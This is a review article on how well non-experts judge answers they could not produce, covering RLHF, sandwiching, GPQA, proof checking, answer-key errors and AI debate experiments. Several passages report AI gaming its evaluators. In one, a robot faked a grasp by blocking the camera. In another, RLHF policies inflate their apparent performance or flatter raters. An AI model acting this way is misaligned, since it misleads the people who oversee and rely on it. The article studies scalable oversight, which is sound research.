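# How accurately non-experts judge answers they could not produce themselves

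## What it means to judge an answer one could not produce

People often have to judge whether an answer is right when they could not have worked it out themselves. Suppose a reader who gave up chemistry at school is given a graduate-level question about the main product of a four-step synthesis, along with two possible answers and a paragraph explaining each. The explanations differ on whether a methyl group moves to the neighbouring carbon in the third step. The reader can follow the English in both paragraphs and look for contradictions, but does not know whether the methyl group would move. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put laypeople in a similar position. They gave 192 online participants two-option questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. Half of the participants read arguments for both options from GPT-4, a language model, and could then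 question the model freely.

A non-expert judge is a person who must decide whether an answer is right but lacks the knowledge, source text, skill or time to produce it. The expertise gap is whatever the answerer has that the judge lacks. Experimenters score the judge against an answer key, which is the set of answers they treat as correct, usually because experts or readers without a time limit chose them.

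Asking non-experts to judge an answer relies on the assumption that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. AI developers rely on it too when they train and test models on human judgments.

### Recognising and producing

Judging an answer is usually assumed to be easier than producing one because it requires less searching. Someone producing an answer has to find it among a vast number of candidates, while a judge examines only one. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a reliable check can also be used to produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The two tasks then differ only in how much searching they require. Whether some shortcut can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question of complexity theory.

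Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, work out when judging an answer is no harder than producing one. This holds if a question has exactly one right answer, because anyone who can produce that answer can judge others by comparing them with it. When there are many right answers, judging can be harder, because the producer can pick an easy one while the judge must assess whatever answer is given. Their example is the task of giving two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. It is easy to produce such a pair by drawing one graph with more lines than the other, but deciding whether two large graphs with equal numbers of lines differ can take far more work. A treatment plan or a piece of legal advice is probably closer to the graph task than to a sudoku, which has only one right answer.

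The argument from search also assumes that the judge has a working check. Anyone who knows the rules can check a sudoku, but the chemistry reader cannot check the third step of the synthesis, because deciding whether the methyl group moves takes the same knowledge as predicting the product. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which is about language models, separates computational cases like the sudoku from factual and aesthetic ones, and notes that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. But people who recognise good prose have read a lot of it, and the chemistry reader has no comparable experience with reaction mechanisms.

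Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, argue that someone judging an answer they could not produce needs checks that are small enough to carry out and have a known chance of exposing a false claim. A conference organiser who could not build a timetable without clashes can still pick one of its J requirements at random and check whether the timetable meets it. If the timetable contains a clash, that check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however the timetable's author defends it. Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the judge, whose reliability in their model depends on effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue. An outsider can make few checks of this kind on an explanation in organic chemistry.

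### What training does with a judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's ratings, approve. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their raters were contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences. Three processes run side by side:

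- The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
- A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better.
- A second network, the reward predictor, adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices so far.

If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the predictor puts the chance that the person prefers clip 1 at exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) extended this method into a general research programme of learning a reward function from the user and then optimising it.

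In this loop, information about what counts as success comes only from the person's choices. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes do little lasting harm because they cancel out over many comparisons. But when most raters make the same mistake, the predictor learns it as part of the goal, and training then moves the agent towards outputs that provoke it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives a small example in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues to the scene, which they could do because they knew what a grasp looks like from the side.

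In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what a system does, and proved conditions under which RLHF must produce policies that inflate their apparent performance or over-justify their behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI write that reward models trained on millions of human judgments pick up labelling artefacts, including higher scores for flattery and for superficial features of style.

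Some tasks can be scored without a person judging the answer. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the game of Go as an example. AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody had to recognise them, because a computer can determine who won each game. Health advice cannot be scored this way, so people have to judge it.

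### Four kinds of expertise gap

Researchers have studied judges who lack quite different things, and the differences decide what sort of help can work.

| Gap | Example | What could settle the matter for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld text | The judge sees the abstract of a paper, the answerer the whole paper | A quotation that the judge knows to be genuine |
| Missing knowledge | A layperson judges an answer in physics or economics | A reference work, if the judge can tell which entry applies |
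| Missing skill | A person who cannot program judges a function; an English speaker judges a translation from French | Running the program on test cases; for the translation, very little |
| Too little time | The judge has five minutes for a story that takes half an hour to read | A pointer to the right page |

Experimenters can easily create judges who lack only time or text. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time, or withholding some relevant facts. This is convenient because similar people with the full text and no time limit can then supply the answer key. But these judges are also unusually well equipped. Someone who has not read a story still knows what would count as evidence about it, and one sentence from the text can settle a dispute. By contrast, the chemistry reader could have every relevant paper and still not know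 which sentence matters.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) observed some of this difference in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered questions with the help of a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. Others worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question. Participants working on the stories asked the assistant for quotations and looked for them in the text, but the exam questions came with no text to search. Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

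Results from an experiment on one kind of gap may therefore not apply to another. Pointing the judge to a passage, for example, may not help a judge who cannot interpret it. Outside the laboratory, a judge may also have several gaps at once. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that people who have AI build software for them are short of time and mental energy as well as expertise, so even a competent programmer may be a weak judge of a large program.

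### Sandwiching

Measuring how often a non-expert judge is wrong requires someone who knows the right answers. Cotra proposed a method, known as sandwiching, that uses tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the more capable group shows how good the supervision could have been. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to reach the same performance using a method of their own.

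Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol. The non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. During that time they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written for the task. The experts grade the result only afterward, so that the grading tests the non-experts' conviction as well as their answers. If a future model outperformed everyone, people would have only their own conviction to rely on. Cotra agreed with a commenter who argued that experts must be entirely absent from training.

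In practice, experiments relax the rules. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used an existing answer key instead of expert graders. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants didn't have to do the hardest part of the exercise, which is working out without feedback whether their method was any good.

A sceptical commenter in the same discussion compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but not the law, and the lawyer is in the opposite position. The commenter argued that although people have worked this way for centuries, an owner who also knew contract law would still usually get a much better contract. The analogy is a fair warning against expecting a quick solution, but it does not show how large the shortfall is. Sandwiching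 at least makes it possible to measure the shortfall.

### Floors, ceilings and the share of the gap closed

The lowest reference point is the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Unaided accuracy is how often the judge is right before seeing any argument, model answer or other help. The expert ceiling is the accuracy of people who have the knowledge, text or time that the judge lacks.

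The ceiling is usually below 100%, and it depends on which experts answer. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 chemistry questions without seeing the papers behind them. They averaged 73.3%, though one reached 94.1% within his own field. When two or three of the eight got the same question wrong, they mostly chose different wrong options, so a panel of chemists sets a higher ceiling than a single chemist.

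With these three points an experimenter can say how much a form of help achieves:

share of the gap closed = (aided − unaided) / (ceiling − unaided)

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, individual accuracy on the exam questions rose from 57.2% to 75.4% with the assistant, which closed 55% of the gap to the 90% ceiling. On the timed stories, it rose from 48.6% to 76.8%, which closed 63% of the gap to the 93.5% ceiling.

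Such shares depend on the scores used for the two ends of the gap. At the upper end, the 90% is the test makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score, and both ceilings describe groups, while the other figures are averages for individuals. At the lower end, the researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task for scoring too well alone (84% and 89%), since a person without a gap cannot show whether help closes it. Including those two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.

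### Right answers accepted, wrong answers rejected

A single accuracy figure hides two different abilities. Suppose a judge sees one answer to a two-option question and accepts or rejects it. Let p be how often the answer is right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·r

The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is 1 − r: the share of wrong answers that get through.

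When an answer comes from a model that is usually right, a judge can beat chance by accepting everything, so the judge's accuracy should be compared with that deference baseline instead. The baseline equals p, which was 75% in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A judge with a = 0.90 and r = 0.40, for example, accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones.

| How often the answer is right (p) | Judge's accuracy | Deference baseline | Right answers among those accepted |
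|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 95% | 97% |

At p = 0.75 the judge adds something. At p = 0.95 the same judge, no less able, does worse than a rubber stamp. The condition for beating deference follows from setting p·a + (1−p)·r > p and moving the first term across:

(1−p)·r > p·(1−a)

The left side represents the wrong answers the judge catches, and the right side represents the right answers the judge rejects. For this judge, the two sides are equal at p = 0.80. As models improve, the left side shrinks because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. At p = 0.95, a judge who caught every wrong answer but still rejected one right answer in ten would score only 90.5%.

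A judge who does worse than deference can still be useful. The last column of the table shows that accepted answers are still slightly more likely to be correct than unfiltered ones, which may suit someone who can tolerate discarding some good answers. The arithmetic also holds a and r fixed, but people who know that a model is usually right may well accept more answers, both right and wrong. With more than two options, a judge who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

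Experimenters set p, the chance that an advocate's answer is right, when they design a study. In consultancy, one advocate argues for an assigned answer that is right half of the time, so a judge who always defers does no better than guessing. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so p equals the model's usual accuracy. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, so the judge has no single answer to defer to.

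More checking does not always improve accuracy, because each further check can also reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits on the two kinds of error. If the judge above made two independent checks and accepted only claims that passed both, r would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and a would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. Accuracy would rise from 65% to 72.5% at p = 0.50, but fall from 77.5% to just under 77% at p = 0.75.

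Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Bowman and colleagues let participants choose among five confidence levels, measured the gap between each level and the actual accuracy at that level, and averaged the gaps. If people who say 42% are right 39% of the time, the error at that level is three points. The assistant reduced the average error from 17 points to 7 on the timed stories but raised it from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. Participants became more accurate on the exam questions, but their average confidence rose more, from 54% to 80%. This matters to a developer who gives more weight to confident judgments.

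### The same people at both tasks

None of these measures tests the original assumption that judging is easier than producing. Testing it requires giving both tasks to the same people, which few studies do. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had 195 American adults each solve three grade-school maths problems and grade nine solutions to other problems. Participants solved 80.8% of their problems correctly. They correctly graded 83.1% of the flawless solutions and 80.3% of those with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, but only 74.5% of those with faulty reasoning and the right answer. They did little better than chance on solutions from which the researchers had deleted an essential step.

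Grading was faster than solving but no more accurate. Even this comparison is biased in the graders' favour, because guessing between "flawless" and "flawed" is right half of the time, while hardly anyone solves a word problem by guessing. The graders could mostly solve the problems themselves, so they had little or no expertise gap, yet they missed the omitted step about half of the time. Results for AI models are mixed. The nine that Sun and colleagues tested solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the best of them caught only 83.4% of the flawed solutions with right answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), however, models were more reliable at judging the steps of their own solutions to hard maths problems than at producing them.

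Multiple-choice tests fall between producing an answer and judging one. The test-taker sees candidate answers but, unlike someone judging a single answer, knows that one of them is right and can find it by elimination or by noticing which option looks different from the rest. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the options without the questions. It picked the right one 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test on which guessing yields 10%, and 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The options therefore contain cues to the right answer, though this result doesn't show whether people use them. GPQA, the graduate-level science test on which researchers have measured what non-experts can do alone, is also multiple-choice. A GPQA score therefore doesn't give a false acceptance rate, which is how often people accept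 a wrong answer when the right one isn't shown beside it.

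## Choosing an answer alone, with and without a web search

The best-known measurement of what non-experts can do without help comes from GPQA, a set of 546 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To build it, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, hired 61 contractors who had a PhD in one of these subjects or were working towards one. Every question went through the same steps:

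1. An expert wrote the question, four options and an explanation of the right answer.
2. Another expert in the field answered it and commented on it, and the writer revised it.
3. A third expert answered the revised version.
4. Three non-experts tried to answer it.

These non-experts were unusually capable, because each was an expert in a different subject. For example, a chemist might get a question about quantum mechanics. The non-experts could use any website but no AI assistants. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question, and took more than half an hour on average. They had good reason to try, because they earned a fee for each question and a larger bonus for a right answer.

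The non-experts chose the right answer 34% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The experts managed 65%, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted slips that the experts admitted in retrospect. With chance as the floor, the non-experts closed (34 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 9/40 of the gap, or about 22%. With 74% as the ceiling they closed 18%. The subjects differ a good deal:

| Subject | Questions | Non-experts | Experts | Share of the gap closed |
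|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 43.2% | 66.7% | 44% |
| Physics | 227 | 32.5% | 57.3% | 23% |
| Chemistry | 214 | 31.4% | 72.0% | 14% |

Perhaps more of the biology questions depend on facts that a search can find. The study can't test this because all the non-experts had web access. Nobody knows how many of their nine points above chance came from searching and how many from general scientific training.

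It is easier to see why searching often fails. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One concerns a black string, a relative of the black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, so a solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker agents, which had web access, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A person with a search engine and no training in the field could easily make the same mistake, since the paper is the right one to find and its formulas look authoritative.

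### Questions chosen because non-experts fail

GPQA's question writers earned bonuses when experts agreed with their answers and when non-experts got them wrong, so they had a financial reason to write questions that non-experts couldn't answer by searching the web. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of graduate science, and the non-experts' score of 34% is partly a result of these bonuses. Bowman and colleagues' participants, working alone, averaged 57.2% on the MMLU exam questions.

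Rein and colleagues then filtered the questions, which widened the gap. The main set leaves out questions that all three non-experts got right and those on which both experts disagreed with the writer. The Diamond set, on which AI developers usually report results, keeps only questions that at most one of the three non-experts got right and on which the experts supported the writer's answer. The 34% comes from all 546 questions, before filtering.

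| Set | Questions | Non-experts | Experts | Pure guessers after the same filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 546 | 34% | 65% | 25% |
| Main | 448 | about 30% | about 72% | 24% |
| Diamond | 198 | about 22% | about 81% | 17% |

The last column shows the effect of the filter alone. Suppose three people guess at random on 64 four-option questions. On average, 27 questions get no right guess, 27 get one, and 10 get two or three. The Diamond rule removes those 10, which leaves 27 right guesses among 162, or one in six. The guessers' accuracy falls from one in four only because the rule removes the questions that more than one of them got right.

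The non-experts' 22% on Diamond is below chance, but guessers would get only 17% under the same selection rule, so the low score does not mean that searching the web misled them. The experts' 81% is biased upward, because the rule keeps questions on which they did well. The gap between the non-experts' 34% and the experts' 65% is a better measure of how much expertise matters on these questions.

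### Lay raters in 2026

Testing new raters can show how well people do on filtered questions when their own answers did not affect the filtering. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 laypeople through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets and collected three to five answers to each. For comparison, they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, every question 20 times and took its most common answer.

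| Dataset | Individual raters | Majority of raters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| QuALITY, hard questions | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| FACTS Search | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| All except SimpleQA | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The way questions were selected also affects several of these rows. Humanity's Last Exam contains only expert-level academic questions that leading models had failed, which lowers both the model's score and the raters'. Many of its questions also have no options to choose from, so guessing earns almost nothing. The hard questions in QuALITY are those that most hurried readers got wrong. Anyone who reads the story can answer most QuALITY questions, so the raters' score of 51.5% probably reflects how little time they spent reading. Bowman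 and colleagues' participants, who worked under a time limit, scored about the same.

The raters must have been looking things up, because SimpleQA Verified consists of short questions about obscure facts, and hardly anyone could answer 80% of them from memory. On FACTS Search, the raters did well when a single search led to the answer, while the model was better at questions that required several steps. The raters' scores fell steeply on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, where the answer usually has to be worked out.

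The laypeople's 38.3% on GPQA Diamond is surprisingly high. If Rein and colleagues' non-experts had answered the Diamond questions again, they would probably have scored between 22% and 34%, because the filter had removed some questions they had got right by luck. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the laypeople's score is based on 88 questions. Hidden use of AI could explain it too. By 2026, a search engine would often show an AI-written answer above its results, and a rater could paste a question into a chatbot in seconds. If one answer in five came from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were guesses, the raters would score 38%. Paid raters may also hurry, which would lower their score. The result is weak evidence that laypeople have become better at graduate science.

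Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by about six points overall, so some of the raters' mistakes were individual slips. But many were on questions that the model also got wrong. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, the majority was right on roughly 29% of the questions the model missed, compared with about 60% of those it got right. People working alone are thus less reliable when the model is wrong, which is when someone supervising it would most need their judgment.

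Someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the majority would have scored almost 78%. When Xu and colleagues chose between them using stated confidence, they scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone. The model's stated confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

The majority beat the model on only one dataset, Hidden Agenda, which tests whether people can detect deception in conversations with an AI. The margin was one question out of 60. Raters were good at noticing social manipulation, which people learn to recognise in ordinary life, so they had little or no expertise gap to overcome.

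### When the whole argument is on the page

A lack of facts cannot explain every failure. Someone checking a short mathematical proof can see the whole argument and only has to decide whether each line follows from the earlier ones. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave this task to eight American undergraduates who were taking a course on writing proofs. Each student read four attempts by earlier students to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, and decided which attempts proved it.

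Argument (d) shows how a faulty proof can look sound. It is meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. But it sets n = 3m, which assumes the conclusion. The algebra that follows, n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), is correct, but it proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². Only two of the eight students correctly rejected this argument at first, and four accepted it. One of them called it the easiest of the four arguments to understand.

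On first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as no better than chance. That is slightly harsh, because 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were right. Still, coin-tossing would do at least that well about one time in ten. By the end of an hour-long interview, 26 of the 32 were right. The interviewer, who was also the students' teacher, never revealed the answers but kept asking questions, and students noticed things they had missed. Without that encouragement, they might well have stopped at their first verdict. Time alone was not enough for one student, who spent 15 minutes on argument (a) and still accepted it.

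Every mistake the students made, at the start and at the end, was to accept a faulty argument. The final false acceptance rate was 25% (6 of 24). Only two students had proved the theorem themselves before judging, and only those two pointed out that (d) proves the converse. This suggests that being able to produce a proof helps in judging one, though two students are very few. One of the two also read a false start of her own into argument (a), so producing a proof can also mislead a judge.

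Nine years later, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians in Britain. A hidden camera tracked where the participants looked.

| Argument | Status | Right verdicts in 2003, first and last (of 8) | Students who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
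|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Odd and even cases | Clearly flawed | 4, then 5 | 9 | 0 |
| (b) By contradiction | Valid in the 2003 key | 5, then 8 | 11 | 7 |
| (c) Short, with a gap | Invalid in the 2003 key | 4, then 6 | 4 | 5 |
| (d) Proves the converse | Clearly flawed | 2, then 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Integral of 1/x | Contestable | – | 11 | 6 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | Clearly flawed | – | 8 | 0 |

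The students answered "valid" 28 times out of 54 (52%) on the three clearly flawed arguments, while the mathematicians never did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent reading. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%, with the mathematicians spending longer on the words that connect the formulas. The mathematicians also looked back and forth more often between consecutive lines, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason for each step. A reader who checks only the algebra will miss the mistake in (d), because it lies in the step between two lines that each look correct.

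The argument about primes contains a false step that anyone could refute with a small example. It relies on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. But 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The hard part is noticing that this line, out of about ten, needs testing. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians at work and saw them test steps with examples and informal reasoning as well as formal deduction.

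The last column of the table also casts doubt on the 2003 answer key. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected argument (b), and five accepted (c). Some complained about style, and others disagreed about how much an author may leave unsaid. If Selden and Selden's students are scored only on (a) and (d), where no mathematician dissented, they gave 6 right verdicts out of 16 at first and 12 at the end. Their first judgments still look poor, but the evidence for this is even weaker than it seemed.

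### What proof-checking software changes

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof in that language, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the author has already proved. Argument (d) would fail at n = 3m, because nothing before that line justifies it. The proof assistant can also list the axioms a finished proof depends on, which would expose an assumption the author had slipped in.

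A formal proof removes much of the expertise gap for a non-expert judge. Because a computer can check it, a person who could not follow a single page can still know that every step is valid. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, and that some of the people who prompted them had no formal mathematical expertise. OpenAI released a formal proof with an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

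People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they care about, which can be tricky. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that looks familiar may mean something slightly different from what a reader expects. A definition that is too narrow can also make a hard theorem easy. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses. That is far less material than the proof, but reading it well still takes knowledge of the subject. Most of the questions that non-experts have to judge, such as whether a treatment is safe or a contract is sound, have no accepted formal version.

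### Errors in the answer key

Every accuracy figure depends on the answer key. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems from current research whose answers nobody had published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90% on them. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the researchers then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked it to find its own mistakes. Its replies pointed to subtle errors in the human solutions. The experts rechecked and corrected their work, and each corrected answer agreed with Astra's, which raised its final score to 49 out of 50.

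The two scores imply that about five of the 50 expert answers were wrong. Specialists wrote these answers to problems they had chosen themselves, usually close to their own published work. Andreas Karch, a physicist who admits he supplied one of the wrong answers, now runs one of his own papers through Astra every day to look for missed errors.

However, the researchers rechecked the key only where Astra disagreed with it, so they would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with the expert. Corrections found this way can only raise Astra's score. The problem is worse for human judges, because nobody rechecks the key when a layperson disagrees with it.

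Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six existing physics tests. On three tests drawn from textbooks and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to a bad question, a wrong key or a faulty grader. The other four were the model's own mistakes. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same value as √6·P/18.

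After correction, the model's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model had about 96 right answers before and 91 after, so the increase came from dropping questions rather than from marking more answers right. Faulty marking seems to matter more on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues worked out their own answers to 56 of these, and the model scored 82.6% on those 56 before they repaired any questions.

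Wrong keys do less damage to comparisons between people than one might fear. Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of four-option questions, and that these errors have nothing to do with what the judges choose. A judge who is really right with probability a, and whose wrong choices fall evenly on the other three options, will appear to be right with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3

Subtracting the 25% that comes from guessing leaves (a − 0.25)(1 − 4e/3), so everyone's lead over chance shrinks by the same factor. With e = 10%, an expert who is right 90% of the time scores about 81%, while a guesser still scores 25%. The factor cancels when one lead is divided by another, so the 9/40 from GPQA would stay the same. That ratio would change if experts tended to share the key writer's mistakes, because they would get credit for those mistakes while non-experts who chose the right answer would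 lose marks.

Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are close to 100%, as they now are on GPQA. The best system that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023, which used GPT-4, scored 39%. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% on the Diamond set for Gemini 3 Pro, well above the experts' 81%, and developers have released stronger models since. At 91.9%, about 16 of the 198 questions are marked wrong. The Diamond filter should have removed many faulty keys, but if even one in twenty of the set's keys is wrong, those errors could account for more than half of the 16. To find out, experts would have to rework each answer, as Chandra and colleagues' contributors did.

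## One advocate or two: the reading-comprehension experiments

To test whether arguments help a judge, an experimenter needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone and an answer key that is mostly right. Questions about long, little-known stories meet both requirements. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option questions about texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science-fiction stories. Two groups of readers tried each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a phrase, then five more seconds to choose an answer. Three to five others read the whole text with no time limit. The answer key is the majority answer among this second group and the question writer. Half of the questions form the hard set, which the timed readers mostly got wrong.

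Pang and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to new readers, again without a time limit. The majority answer among three readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The experts in these experiments are people who have spent about half an hour reading a story.

Hiding the story from the judge creates a clean expertise gap. Because the story is invented, the judge can't answer from memory or by looking things up, and general intelligence helps little. Researchers can recreate the gap with each new story.

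One question, for example, is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The ship's machine tells the passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged, which fits both answers. It also says "My masters merely wish to question and examine you", which doesn't sound like bounty hunters. A judge who can't read the story sees the second line only if somebody quotes it.

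### How a debate and a consultancy run

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, worked out rules that later experimenters adapted. Their debates run as follows:

1. Two debaters who have read the story each get one of two answers to defend, at random. One of the answers is right.
2. The judge, who has not read the story, reads the question and both answers and gives each answer a probability.
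3. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
4. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see. Debater A then replies, followed by debater B.
5. Step 4 repeats until the judge decides to stop. The last probabilities are the verdict.

Each speech has at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations from the story. The judge sees the quotations highlighted and knows that they are exact, but not whether they are representative. The judge receives both opening statements together, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would reveal which debater is dishonest.

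In a consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, defends a randomly chosen answer. The judge still sees both answers, and questions the consultant for as long as seems worthwhile. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge has the same amount to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the consultant deliberately argues for a falsehood half the time.

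The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is how many times the judge chose to continue. Saying 50% earns −1 whatever the answer. Saying 90% earns −0.15 if that answer is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. Under this rule a judge does best on average by reporting exactly what he or she believes. The second term makes the judge stop when another round is unlikely to help. At 90% confidence, one more round is worth its cost if it would raise confidence to 92%. A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge gives the debater's answer, with no charge for length, so that a losing debater has no reason to hurry towards the end.

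### Arguments beside an open book

The earliest experiments on these questions let judges see the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge to choose a wrong answer as for a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the full story and chose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments.

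About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and 21 of the 91 respondents had ignored them, some after being misled.

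The arguments may have failed because neither side answered the other. The same group tested this a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They had ten writers add a rebuttal to each argument, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and the extracts, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Judges could also abstain, and the arguments seemed to turn some abstentions and right answers into wrong ones, which rose from about 17% to 21%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously, judges abstained on about a fifth to a quarter of the questions and were wrong on 13% to 14%, with or without arguments.

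### What happened when the story was hidden

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of the student debate team and six of the researchers, who took turns debating and judging. The questions were hard and needed more than a sentence or two of context. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for human experts.

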